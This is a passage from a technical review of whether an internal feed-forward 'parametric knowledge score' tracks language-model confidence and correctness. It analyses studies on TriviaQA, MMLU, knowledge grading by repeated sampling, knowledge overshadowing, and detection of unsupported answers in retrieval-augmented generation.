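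Results from Chen and colleagues also suggest that PKS carries some information about errors. They used a fitted PKS threshold to choose which of 300 questions to pass to an additional reasoning step. Accuracy was 82.1%, compared with 80.0% when they chose the same number of questions at random and 85.7% when they passed on all of them. They don't report results for a threshold on entropy or answer probability, so PKS may do no better here than a simpler measure of confidence.

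### Near chance on multiple choice

On MMLU, the PKS forests were almost useless. The highest AUC was 0.555, and for four of the five models the forest was less accurate than always predicting the more common outcome. Liu and colleagues did not compute PKS for Llama 2 13B because it required too much computation.

| Model | Majority accuracy | PKS accuracy | Stated accuracy | PKS AUC | Logit-lens AUC | Stated AUC |
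|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.604 | 0.605 | 0.603 | 0.537 | 0.798 | 0.590 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.538 | – | 0.497 | – | 0.771 | 0.501 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.548 | 0.543 | 0.547 | 0.543 | 0.767 | 0.560 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 | 0.705 | 0.718 | 0.555 | 0.843 | 0.557 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.692 | 0.691 | 0.705 | 0.541 | 0.939 | 0.562 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.627 | 0.618 | 0.627 | 0.538 | 0.711 | 0.629 |

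Liu and colleagues suggest that PKS may work only for open-ended questions and not for multiple-choice questions with single-token answers. This doesn't explain why the score fails on MMLU, because MMLU differs from TriviaQA in several ways. Errors on MMLU are predictable, since the logit-lens features reached AUCs of 0.711 to 0.939. The models' internal vectors therefore contain information that separates right answers from wrong ones, but calculating PKS loses that information.

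The most natural explanation is that the model's answer is an option letter rather than a fact. One MMLU question asks which bones develop by a particular process, and the correct option is B, "the ribs and sternum". Nothing the model learned about bones in training links them to B. The model has to use its knowledge to compare the options, and it may do much of this while processing their text. At the end, it would only have to find the letter of the chosen option, which attention can retrieve from the prompt. PKS at the letter would then measure little of the knowledge that decided the answer. To test this, one could ask the model to write out the chosen option instead of its letter and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. If PKS then predicted correctness, the use of letters would explain why it hadn't before.

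If PKS still failed, the answer options might be the cause, since recognizing a correct answer is a different task from producing one. Asking the same questions without the options would test this, at least for questions that still make sense without them.

The subject matter also differs. Another MMLU question asks for the total spin of the electrons in a nitrogen atom, which a model could work out from general rules instead of recalling. For this kind of question, the amount of stored knowledge used may have little to do with whether the answer is right. Turning the TriviaQA questions into lettered multiple-choice questions could separate the effect of subject matter from that of format. If the AUC of PKS fell from about 0.74 to about 0.54 on the same facts, subject matter could not be the main reason for the failure.

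PKS may also have been measured one token too late, which would affect one-token answers most. If Liu and colleagues followed the published formula literally, their PKS for the answer "B" describes how the model predicted the end of its reply, which would be much the same whether B was right or wrong. Recalculating PKS at the position just before the letter would settle this, and it is the easiest of these tests because the models would not need to answer any new questions.

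A single-token answer also gives only one measurement per layer, so noise cannot be averaged out across tokens. Restricting TriviaQA to questions with one-token answers would show how much this matters. But it would also remove differences in answer length, so a sharp fall in AUC could come from noise or from the loss of clues in the form of the answer. Scoring only the first token of every trivia answer, whatever its length, would help to separate these two causes.

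An earlier study hints that feed-forward layers can be informative about such questions. In *InternalInspector I²*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on the full attention, feed-forward and hidden vectors of Llama 2 7B instead of a single number per layer. They took the vectors at the last token of the input, where the model predicts the first token of its answer. They found that the feed-forward vectors mattered more for factual tasks, among which they count both TriviaQA and MMLU, while attention mattered more for tasks such as reading comprehension. If this holds for MMLU alone, the problem lies in how PKS summarizes the feed-forward layers or where it is measured, not in the layers themselves.

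### Predicting correctness does not establish a link with confidence

The hypothesis is about confidence, but the classifiers predict correctness, so it would remain untested even if PKS had worked on both data sets. These are easily confused because many researchers use "confidence" to mean an estimate of correctness. Beigi and colleagues, for example, define it as the probability that a prediction is correct, and train their classifier to estimate that probability. Any score that predicts correctness is evidence of confidence by this definition, but such an estimate may disagree completely with the model's own probabilities, as the probe did in the Volvo example.

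In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) define uncertainty as the spread of the model's predictions, which has no right or wrong value, and confidence as the model's belief that its prediction is correct. They note that most studies judge a measure of uncertainty by how well it predicts correctness. In their scheme, whether the measure reflects the model's stored knowledge is a separate question, and a measure that passes one test may fail the other.

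Four invented answers show why PKS and confidence can both predict correctness and still move in opposite directions:

| Answer | PKS | Answer probability | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.5 | yes |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.9 | yes |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.3 | no |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.7 | no |

The right answer has the higher PKS in three of the four pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUC of PKS is 0.75, about what Liu and colleagues found. Answer probability also has an AUC of 0.75. Yet the correlation between PKS and answer probability is −0.6. Among the right answers, the one with the higher PKS has the lower probability, and the same is true among the wrong answers.

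In general, suppose PKS has a correlation of *a* with correctness and confidence has a correlation of *b*. Their correlation with each other can be anywhere in this range:

*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, this is 0.25 ± 0.75, or −0.5 to 1. If we picture each variable as an arrow, the correlation between two variables is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 60 degrees. The arrows for PKS and confidence are both 60 degrees from the arrow for correctness, but they may point in the same direction (a correlation of 1) or lie on opposite sides of the correctness arrow, 120 degrees apart (a correlation of −0.5).

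These values are realistic for TriviaQA. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width and 60% of the answers are right, an AUC of 0.75 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.42 with correctness, and an AUC of 0.85 to about 0.58. A PKS-based score with an AUC of 0.75 and a confidence measure with an AUC of 0.85 could then have any correlation with each other from −0.49 to 0.98. Two measures' correlations with correctness, *a* and *b*, guarantee that the measures are positively correlated with each other only when *a*² + *b*² is greater than 1. Two equally good predictors would each need an AUC of about 0.93 to reach that threshold, and no AUC in the TriviaQA table is above 0.85.

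The calculation also favors the hypothesis, because it assumes that higher PKS goes with right answers. A random forest doesn't need that assumption, and its AUC describes the score it builds from all the layers, not PKS itself. Liu and colleagues don't report whether PKS was higher or lower for right answers than for wrong ones, in any layer or on average.

PKS and correctness could well be negatively correlated in the later layers, since those layers have little left to change when a question is easy. Measuring the correlation separately for each layer would show its direction and take far less computation than training the forests did.

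### The missing correlation

There seems to be no published correlation between PKS and a model's confidence on questions answered from memory. Liu and colleagues report none in the text, tables or appendices of their paper, although they had the data to calculate one. For the same trivia answers, they computed both PKS and the negative log-probability of the output tokens at the final layer, a direct measure of probability confidence. They also collected two stated confidences for each question. They only compared how well each of these measures predicted correctness on its own.

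Chen and colleagues come close to testing the link between PKS and confidence. On their family questions, they correlated PKS and entropy with the usefulness of the supplied text, but not with each other. Given those two correlations (0.29 and 0.49), the formula above allows any correlation between PKS and entropy from −0.70 to 0.98. If usefulness were the only thing connecting them, it would be about 0.14. The paper aligns the signs of its correlations with the expected direction, which for entropy is presumably a fall as the text becomes more useful. On that reading, a correlation of 0.14 would mean that high PKS goes slightly with high entropy and thus with low confidence, the reverse of the hypothesis. However, all these questions came with a supplied text, so the result may not carry over to questions answered purely from memory.

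Studies of similar internal scores have the same gap. *ICR Probe (2025)* measures how much attention and the feed-forward layer each contribute to updates of the residual stream, and combines the values from all layers to detect hallucinations. *NeuroActiSep (2026)* scores individual neurons in the feed-forward layers by how far their average effect on the residual stream differs between two classes of answers, then builds a classifier of factual hallucinations from selected neurons. These neurons separate the two classes but don't necessarily supply facts, and their relation to the model's confidence remains unknown.

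In principle, an internal score could track probability confidence perfectly. Liang and colleagues point out that the updates from all the attention heads and feed-forward layers together determine the output probabilities. PKS keeps only one number from each feed-forward update, and how much information about confidence it retains has to be measured.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence (2026)* has the design closest to what is needed, since it tries to explain differences in stated confidence instead of correctness. It tests whether residual stream vectors account for any of these differences beyond what the answer's log-probabilities explain. Replacing the vectors with PKS would test the hypothesis for stated confidence. The correlation is unlikely to be very high, because stated confidence is noisy. Ratings of the same question-answer pairs from two runs, one of which had the answers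 in the prompt, correlated at 0.63. If the remaining variation is random noise, even a perfect measure of the stable part would correlate with a single rating at only about √0.63, or 0.79.

A direct test must also compare measures of the same answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence (2026)* applies this rule to stated confidence, token probabilities and the label of right or wrong, and PKS should follow it too. Liu and colleagues already collect a suitable stated confidence after the model answers. The one they collect beforehand concerns the model's general ability to answer the question, so it can't be matched to the PKS of a particular answer.

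Researchers could ask a model open-ended questions, calculate PKS at the positions that predict the answer's tokens, and correlate it with the geometric mean of those tokens' probabilities. They would do this separately for each layer and report the sign of each correlation. Comparing only answers of the same length would keep routine words from determining the result.

The last layer needs separate analysis because the distribution after its feed-forward layer is the model's output distribution, so PKS and the answer's probability are both calculated using it. If the feed-forward layer turns an evenly spread prediction into a near-certain one, both are high by construction. A correlation found only in the last layer would therefore be weak evidence for the hypothesis.

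## Whether confidence follows what the model knows

There may be no published correlation between PKS and confidence for questions answered from memory, but several studies compare a model's confidence with what it knows. If using stored knowledge raises confidence, and models usually use the facts they have, they should be more confident when they know the answer than when they don't. This test is indirect because a model that answers with low confidence may know the fact but have failed to use it, and a model may be confident about a fact it knows well for some reason other than using it.

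### Grading knowledge by repeated sampling

A single answer is a poor test of whether a model knows a fact, because a right answer can be luck and a wrong one a slip. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust Context*, therefore had models answer each question 32 times, with no supporting passage and some randomness in the choice of tokens. They graded the model's knowledge by its share of right answers:

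| Grade | Share of right answers | Right answers out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Highly Known | at least 0.85 | 28 to 32 |
| Maybe Known | from 0.30 to just under 0.85 | 10 to 27 |
| Weakly Known | above 0 but under 0.30 | 1 to 9 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 |

In one example, a model names St. Louis as the host of the 1904 Summer Olympics in 28 of 32 answers, so the fact is graded Highly Known. One more wrong answer would have made it Maybe Known. The lowest grade, Unknown, is also approximate. A model that gives the right answer 2% of the time has about an even chance of never giving it in 32 attempts, so "Unknown" means only that the model rarely produces the fact.

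Zhou and colleagues compared these grades with the model's confidence in a single answer generated without randomness. For most models, they measured confidence as an average of the token probabilities. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B. In every model, more than 95% of the questions answered with a confidence of at least 0.95 were Highly Known, the top grade. With a cutoff of 0.90, the share was above 88%. Answers with a confidence below 0.70 overlapped little with the top grade.

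These shares are far higher than expected for randomly selected questions. In a later experiment with 300 questions, GPT-4o answered 50% correctly from memory alone, and GPT-3.5 Turbo 32%. The models can therefore reliably produce the facts they are highly confident about.

However, both measures come from the same output probabilities, so they are not independent. The model generated the 32 answers at a temperature (randomness setting) of 0.5, which squares each token's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the right answer is a single token with a probability of 0.95 and its only rival has 0.05, the model will give the right answer 99.7% of the time. A right answer with a confidence of 0.95 will therefore almost automatically be Highly Known, while a wrong answer with the same confidence will leave the right one almost no chance of appearing. The main finding therefore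 amounts to a result about accuracy, namely that more than 95% of the most confident answers were right.

The overlap is even greater for the Claude models. Their provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, so Zhou and colleagues generated 16 more answers and used the share that matched the original answer as the model's confidence. When the original answer is right, this is nearly the same calculation as the grade. A more independent grade would use different questions about the same fact, such as the four that Calderon and colleagues require a model to answer, two of which ask about the fact in reverse. One could then check whether confidence in the original answer is higher when the model also gets the other three right.

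### A famous subject or a known fact

Confidence could also depend on how familiar the subject is, whether or not the model knows the particular fact. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, tried to separate familiarity from knowledge of the fact. He took 200 questions, such as who directed a certain film, from a data set that records how many views each subject's Wikipedia page gets. Half were about the most viewed subjects and half about the least viewed. He had eight model versions reason step by step, rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and then answer.

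Across all the questions, confidence had a rank correlation of 0.305 with page views. Among the obscure subjects alone, the correlation was −0.005, indistinguishable from zero. But models were slightly more confident about an obscure subject if they had known the specific fact, meaning they had earlier answered the question correctly without a document. That correlation was 0.134.

The pooled figure of 0.305 is misleading because it combines two groups that differ in both fame and confidence. Suppose three obscure subjects have fame scores of 1, 2 and 3 and confidence ratings of 3, 2 and 3, while three famous ones have fame scores of 7, 8 and 9 and ratings of 5, 4 and 5. The correlation between fame and confidence is zero within each group but 0.87 across all six subjects. According to Jeripity Venkata, his data follow the same pattern. The models' confidence ratings tended to be 5 for famous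 subjects and 3 for obscure ones, but they did not rise with fame within either group.

His design exaggerates this contrast, as he partly acknowledges. Leaving out moderately famous subjects widens the gap between the groups and limits how much fame varies within each. A near-zero correlation among very obscure subjects doesn't rule out a gradual effect of fame over a wider range.

A correlation of 0.134 accounts for about 2% of the variation in confidence. If a third of the answers had been right and the ratings followed bell curves, it would correspond to an AUC of about 0.58. The signal is weak, though the experiment may understate it. Every prompt in the main experiment contained a document with a wrong answer, and on obscure subjects the models often repeated that answer. The confidence rating then applied to the document's answer, even if the model had stored the right one.

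One set of prompts told the models to use only the document, so those ratings measured confidence in the document. Jeripity Venkata's correlation of −0.005 seems to include these responses, because its p-value of 0.81 implies at least 1,800 responses and the other prompts produced no more than 1,600 on obscure subjects. If the 0.134 figure also includes responses from the document-only prompts, knowing a fact may matter more for confidence in a remembered answer than that figure suggests.

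The models differ considerably. The table shows how confidence correlated with fame and with knowing the fact in the seven model versions with both figures available. "Thinking" means the model produced internal reasoning before its reply.

| Model | Correlation with fame | Correlation with knowing the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.384 | 0.387 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking | 0.389 | 0.396 |
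| DeepSeek V3 | 0.291 | 0.283 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.316 | 0.245 |
| GPT-4o | 0.312 | 0.211 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.234 | 0.132 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0.196 | 0.104 |

Jeripity Venkata concludes that Claude's confidence follows fame and knowledge equally, while the confidence of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama follows fame more closely than knowledge. But these correlations appear to pool famous and obscure subjects, so they have the same problem as the 0.305. Models presumably know more facts about famous subjects, so a model that based its ratings only on fame would still have a positive correlation in the last column. Gemini's low figures may also reflect how it used the scale, since one version gave a 5 in 91% of its responses. Correlations within each group, reported separately for each model, would be more informative.

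Even if a model's confidence clearly correlated with whether it knows a fact, that would not prove that the model detects its own knowledge. Some facts are easy for nearly every model, so a model could do well by rating how easy a question looks. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), a study of confidence judgments by 20 leading models, reaches the skeptical conclusion in its title. One way to test whether a model detects its own knowledge is to check whether its confidence predicts its errors better than another model's confidence does. Familiarity with a name may also affect confidence separately, through internal features that respond to known entities.

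Zhou and colleagues probably found a stronger result than Jeripity Venkata for several reasons, one of which is that they used output probabilities, while Jeripity Venkata used ratings that the models wrote. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that stated confidence was essentially uncorrelated with accuracy before fine-tuning (further training), and that fine-tuning improved it substantially in all 10 models and on all 5 data sets tested. A weak correlation between a model's knowledge and its ratings before fine-tuning is therefore not good evidence that its output probabilities are unrelated to what it knows.

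### Knowledge that does not reach the answer

Repeated sampling can't detect knowledge that a model never puts into an answer. Gekhman and colleagues, whose probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first in the B58 example, studied such cases with about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal vectors ranks right answers above wrong ones more often than any score based on its output probabilities does, by a statistically significant margin.

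Hidden knowledge appeared in all three models and for all four kinds of question. The probe's share of correctly ordered pairs was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best output-based score (for example, 0.70 compared with 0.50). The average difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, so the gap between stored and expressed knowledge varies a lot between models.

Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and for 56% of the questions every answer was wrong. When they added the right answer to the candidates, the probe ranked it above every wrong one in 9% of questions. In 7.2% of questions, the model also gave the right answer a probability below 0.01. With only 32 samples, these facts would almost certainly be graded Unknown.

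Part of this result may come from how the added answers look. The right answers came from a data set of properly written names, while many of the sampled answers were probably less polished. A probe might score "Volvo Buses" highly partly because it looks like a company's full name. Adding a wrong name of the same type that the model had also never sampled would show how often the probe scores a well-written added name highly even when it is wrong.

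The output-based scores also disagreed with each other. In every test, P(True), which has the model check a proposed answer, ranked answers better than the probability of generating them did. A model can be very unlikely to generate a right answer but rate it as very likely to be correct when checking it, as Gemma did with "Volvo Buses".

In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024), Tao, Wang and colleagues use a simpler way to look for unexpressed knowledge, which is to check whether the right answer is among the tokens the model rates most probable. For example, a model asked for the capital of Washington state may answer "Seattle" while also giving "Olympia" a high probability. Their measure, Hits@k, is the share of questions for which the right answer is among the top k tokens. Llama 3 8B scored 17.2% for the top token alone and 57.9% for the top five on questions from DBpedia, a database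 of facts from Wikipedia.

The jump from 17.2% to 57.9% is hard to interpret. A token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the right answer, so "the" would match "Athens", and including more tokens will produce more of these accidental matches. Some results with the top 100 tokens also look odd for a measure of knowledge. On questions about the best-known books, for instance, Llama 3 8B scored about 68%, while the much larger Llama 3 70B scored 44%. Even a genuine match doesn't show that the model knows the fact, because a model that lists five large cities in Washington may include the capital without knowing which city is the capital.

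Another experiment by Tao and colleagues provides better evidence because it uses the model's actual answers. The prompt allowed models to reply "unsure", and Llama 3 8B gave uninformative replies to more than half of the DBpedia questions. When they blocked the tokens for "unsure", accuracy on the best-known subjects rose from 9.8% to 13.6% for this model and from 11.2% to 23.0% for Llama 3 70B. Some of the new correct answers must be lucky guesses, since forcing a model to answer can only raise its accuracy. But many of the questions have many possible answers, so luck is unlikely to explain the 70B model's gain of about 12 points.

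These studies rule out the idea that a model will be confident in a right answer whenever the fact is somewhere in its weights. Unexpressed knowledge is still consistent with the hypothesis that confidence tracks the use of stored knowledge. If the model hasn't used the fact to produce its answer, the hypothesis gives no reason to expect high confidence.

How much a model can recall also depends on whether it reasons before answering. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning helps even with simple questions that have no steps to work through, and that it lets the model reach some answers it otherwise can't. The paper attributes this to two causes: the extra tokens give the model more computation regardless of their content, and writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. Testing knowledge without reasoning but measuring confidence with reasoning therefore compares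 two different conditions.

Written reasoning also makes the use of stored knowledge harder to measure. If a model recalls "Olympia" while reasoning and then repeats it as its answer, attention can copy the word from the reasoning. PKS at the final answer could then be low, even though the fact came from the weights. One would have to compute PKS where the fact first appears in the reasoning.

### Confident errors from memory

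A confident error shows that confidence doesn't always track truth, but it counts against the hypothesis only if the model also used little stored knowledge to produce it. That condition probably doesn't hold for Gemma's answer of "BMW" to the B58 question, or for a popular misconception that a model has learned from many sources.

A common fact can also crowd out a rarer one. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that named Kim Jong Un as a famous singer in North Korea. The model has linked the name strongly to the country, and this link outweighs the word "singer". Overshadowing can happen even when every statement in the training text is true, because the model combines parts of two true facts into a false one.

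Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial statements. The statements came in pairs that shared most of their words but differed in one part and in the ending, like "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day". The common version appeared 2 to 100 times as often as the rare one. The researchers measured the relative error rate, which is how often a model gave the common ending to the rare prompt, divided by how often it gave that ending to the common prompt. If these rates are 30% and 90%, the relative error rate is one third.

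The relative error rate rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the ratio between common and rare statements:

relative error rate = α log(P/P₀)

P is the ratio, and α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. Raising the ratio from 5:1 to 10:1 therefore adds as many errors as raising it from 50:1 to 100:1. The error rate also rose with the logarithm of the model's size and of the prompt's length relative to its distinctive part. Predictions from the fitted lines for existing models fine-tuned on new, invented facts were off by 8.0% on average.

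These error rates don't measure how confident the models were. If the models give the common ending to 60% of rare prompts, they might give it every time on 60% of the prompts and never on the rest, which would mean high confidence throughout. Or they might give it 60% of the time on each prompt, which would mean considerable doubt.

Some evidence suggests that overshadowed answers can be confident. One method meant to improve accuracy, which generates several answers and selects the most consistent one, lowered the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 20.8% to 16.4% on one of Zhang and colleagues' tests of overshadowing. They suggest that such methods may reinforce the bias toward popular knowledge. If so, the model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, and a measure of confidence based on agreement would have been high.

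According to *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), another sign of the problem is that deleting the overshadowed words from the prompt barely changes the output probabilities. The model in the example answers almost as if the question were about a famous person in North Korea. Its confidence may be appropriate for that question and could well come from a strong association. Overshadowing is therefore compatible with the hypothesis, although nobody seems to have measured PKS on overshadowed answers.

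The rarer fact can still influence the output. Zhang and colleagues propose a correction that compares the probabilities with and without the overshadowed word and favors answers that the word makes more likely. Suppose the question asks for a famous African researcher in machine learning, and the model gives Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, a probability of 0.50 with the word "African" and 0.55 without it. If another researcher has 0.10 with the word and 0.01 without it, the correction ranks the second researcher higher because the word raises that researcher's probability tenfold. The correction raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on questions about time from 41.4% to 65.0%. So in many cases the output probabilities contained evidence for the right answer, even though the popular answer had a higher probability.

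A model's stored knowledge can also be out of date. If its training text names someone as prime minister, the model may still give that name with great confidence long after that person has left office. The model has recalled a fact it learned well and is confident in it, so the hypothesis holds even though the answer is false.

*The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* (ICML 2026) reports that partial or outdated memory causes much more overconfidence than complete ignorance or reasoning from supplied evidence. The study weakened models in several ways, such as degrading part of their memory, cutting their reasoning short, or storing their weights less precisely. Models with similar accuracy often differed greatly in calibration, and in some narrow ranges they remained highly confident after losing much of their ability.

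A model with partial knowledge of a topic can be more overconfident than one with none, because overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy. Suppose a model with no memory of a topic gets 5% of its answers right and has an average confidence of 15%. It is overconfident by 10 points. A model with partial memory might get 40% right with an average confidence of 85%, which makes it overconfident by 45 points. Such a model may also fail to search for information it needs.

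Whether this breaks the link between use and confidence depends on what the damaged memory still contributes. The remaining associations might be strong enough to favor one answer but too coarse to identify the right one. A model might retain that a composer was Belgian and confidently give Brussels as his birthplace. Use and confidence would then both be high. If the damage greatly reduced the feed-forward layers' contribution but confidence stayed the same, that would count against the hypothesis. Measuring PKS as the damage increases could distinguish these possibilities.

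The errors hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis are those a model makes with high confidence even though it can reliably give the right answer. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors in Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2. They counted a fact as known if the model got it right in all six attempts, five of them with some randomness. They then asked the same question in a different setting. In one version, the user talks like a child who needs help with a school project. In another, two students are preparing for a test, and the one answering the questions only needs a passing grade.

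These changes caused the models to get some known facts wrong. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the runner-up's, and the spread of meanings among sampled answers. They counted an error as confident if its certainty was above the cutoff that best separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were confident, depending on the model, data set and measure.

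The models were still more confident in right answers overall, so confidence remained informative, though less so in models trained to follow instructions. In the child setting, about 20% of the original Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. The Gemma model with 27 billion weights was at least as confident in its errors as the 9-billion version.

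The confident errors were also fairly consistent across the two settings. Simhi and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing the number of questions with confident errors in both settings by the number with confident errors in at least one. For Mistral on TriviaQA, with confidence measured by first-token probability, the overlap was 28%, compared with 5% for randomly chosen groups of errors of the same size.

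Simhi and colleagues did not measure how much stored knowledge contributed to these errors. The model evidently didn't use the right fact, but it might have used a competing association, as in the B58 example. The consistency across settings fits this explanation, because a competing association would depend on the question rather than the wording around it.

The confidence could also come from the prompt. A model that continues a story about a mediocre student may be imitating someone who gets answers wrong, which would make a wrong answer a good prediction of the next words. If the model can produce that answer with little use of stored knowledge, it could be highly confident while using little of what it knows, contrary to the hypothesis. One test would be to take questions that a model answers correctly in a plain prompt and wrongly in the student prompt, select pairs of answers with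 similar confidence and length, and compare their PKS. Much lower scores for the wrong answers would suggest that the model's confidence in them came from the prompt rather than from stored knowledge.

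## Stored knowledge and unsupported answers when a document is supplied

In RAG, the prompt usually contains the answer, so heavy use of stored knowledge could mean that the model is ignoring the document. An answer is unsupported if it contradicts the document or has no basis in it, even if it is true. Sun and colleagues found higher PKS in unsupported answers than in supported ones. Dassen and colleagues, using their own score, found that feed-forward layers contribute more strongly to correct citations than to wrong ones. These results seem to conflict on whether strong recall is a sign of a bad answer.

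### Higher PKS in unsupported answers

Sun and colleagues studied the chat version of Llama 2 7B on RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which human annotators marked unsupported content. The answers come from three tasks: answering questions from passages, turning structured data into text, and summarizing news. The study covers cases where the supplied text is accurate and relevant, so a poor search can't explain the errors.

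Average PKS was higher for answers with unsupported content than for truthful ones, both in the later layers and across all layers. At least for this model and data set, higher PKS goes with worse answers. Liu and colleagues' trivia experiment left out the direction of this relationship.

They also used the External Context Score (ECS) to measure how much the model uses the document. For each attention head, they take the 10% of document tokens that the head attends to most and average their final-layer vectors. ECS is the cosine similarity between this average and the final-layer vector of the generated token. ECS was higher in truthful answers for 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads. This is less surprising than the PKS result, because an answer that stays close to the document should resemble the text the model attended to.

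The raw differences in PKS are so small that Sun and colleagues multiply them by 10 million to plot them, although PKS can in theory reach 0.693. The differences may be this small partly because of how they compute the score. If their code averages over the 32,000 tokens of Llama 2's vocabulary instead of summing over them, a difference of 0.01 nats would shrink to about 0.0000003, or 3 on the plot.

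Averaging over the answer makes the difference even smaller. If five tokens in a 100-token answer are unsupported and PKS is 0.1 nats higher at those five, the average for the answer rises by only 0.005 nats. A small difference can still be informative if PKS varies little between answers. With the best layers, the correlation between PKS and the unsupported label was 0.33, so PKS accounts for about 11% of the variation in the label.

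Some of the gap could arise because one task, such as writing text from data, produces both higher PKS and more unsupported content. Since RAGTruth marks the unsupported words, one could control for differences between tasks and between questions by comparing PKS inside and outside the marked passages of the same answer.

Sun and colleagues also tested which of the model's truthful answers it could give without the documents. They asked it to respond without them and had GPT-4o compare the response with the truthful answer the model had given with the documents. If the two matched, they counted the answer as known. PKS was lower for these known answers than for unsupported ones.

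PKS may be lower in the known group only because every answer in that group was truthful, and truthful answers already had lower PKS. The result could therefore be the same if knowing the answer made no difference. The known group probably also contains few news summaries, since a model can't summarize an article it hasn't seen. Comparing known and unknown answers among the truthful ones, separately for each task, would isolate the effect of knowledge.

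### Changing the layers to look for a cause

Sun and colleagues then substituted random noise for the attention scores of 32 "copying heads", which tend to carry tokens from one position to another. In a separate test, they multiplied by ten the output of the five feed-forward layers whose PKS was most closely related to unsupported answers. As controls, they made the same changes to other heads in the same layers and to neighbouring feed-forward layers. In both tests, changing the selected parts affected the probability of truthful answers more than changing the controls did.

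The result for attention fits the idea that these heads help the model use the document. The feed-forward result is harder to interpret because multiplying a layer's output by ten takes it far outside its normal range. This will disrupt the model more if the layer usually adds a long vector than if it adds a short one, whatever knowledge the layer contains.

The researchers measured only the probability of truthful answers, so we can't tell what replaced them. If the probability of a truthful answer falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the missing 0.4 might go to a false fact from memory or be spread over thousands of irrelevant tokens. Only the first outcome would show stored knowledge overriding the document. Smaller increases would make a better test, if the researchers also tracked the probability of the answer the model gives without a document.

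### PKS and confidence as detectors

The detector built from these scores, also called ReDeEP, adds up PKS over selected layers and subtracts ECS over selected heads, with a positive weight on each:

unsupported-answer score = α × (sum of PKS) − β × (sum of ECS)

One version of the detector scores each token, and the other splits the document and the answer into chunks and uses a separate model to compare their meanings. Because the weight on PKS must be positive, the detector treats a high PKS as a sign that the answer may be unsupported.

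For this hypothesis, the main competing measures are those based on confidence. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a perplexity of 2 corresponds to an average probability of 0.5. Length-normalized entropy measures uncertainty across several generated answers, adjusting for their length. The table shows AUC for detecting unsupported answers on RAGTruth and on Dolly, a smaller collection that also supplies accurate documents.

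| Score | Llama 2 7B, RAGTruth | Llama 3 8B, RAGTruth | Llama 2 7B, Dolly | Llama 3 8B, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.509 | 0.624 | 0.683 | 0.592 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.591 | 0.702 | 0.700 | 0.601 |
| P(True) | 0.709 | 0.632 | 0.601 | 0.687 |
| PKS alone, tokens | 0.695 | 0.610 | 0.667 | 0.633 |
| PKS alone, chunks | 0.618 | 0.608 | 0.638 | 0.733 |
| ECS alone, tokens | 0.723 | 0.734 | 0.663 | 0.611 |
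| ECS alone, chunks | 0.710 | 0.692 | 0.755 | 0.617 |
| ReDeEP, tokens | 0.733 | 0.752 | 0.688 | 0.670 |
| ReDeEP, chunks | 0.746 | 0.729 | 0.795 | 0.735 |

For Llama 2 7B on RAGTruth, the chunk version of ReDeEP scores 0.746, while perplexity scores 0.509, no better than guessing. But perplexity is a weak baseline here. P(True) scores 0.709 on the same answers, slightly above PKS alone. For Llama 3 8B on RAGTruth, length-normalized entropy (0.702) scores well above PKS (0.610).

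Most of ReDeEP's success on RAGTruth comes from ECS. Adding PKS to ECS raises AUC by 0.01 to 0.02 in the token version and by about 0.04 in the chunk version. PKS contributes more on Dolly, where it adds between 0.03 and 0.12. In the chunk version for Llama 3 8B, PKS alone does almost as well as the full detector.

The Llama 2 7B results don't fit the hypothesis well. Unsupported answers had higher PKS than truthful ones but about the same perplexity, so higher PKS did not come with noticeably more confidence on average. PKS and confidence could still be linked within each group. PKS has a correlation of 0.33 with the label and perplexity has a correlation of about zero, which allows any correlation between PKS and perplexity from −0.94 to 0.94. Sun and colleagues computed both measures for the same answers but don't report how they are related.

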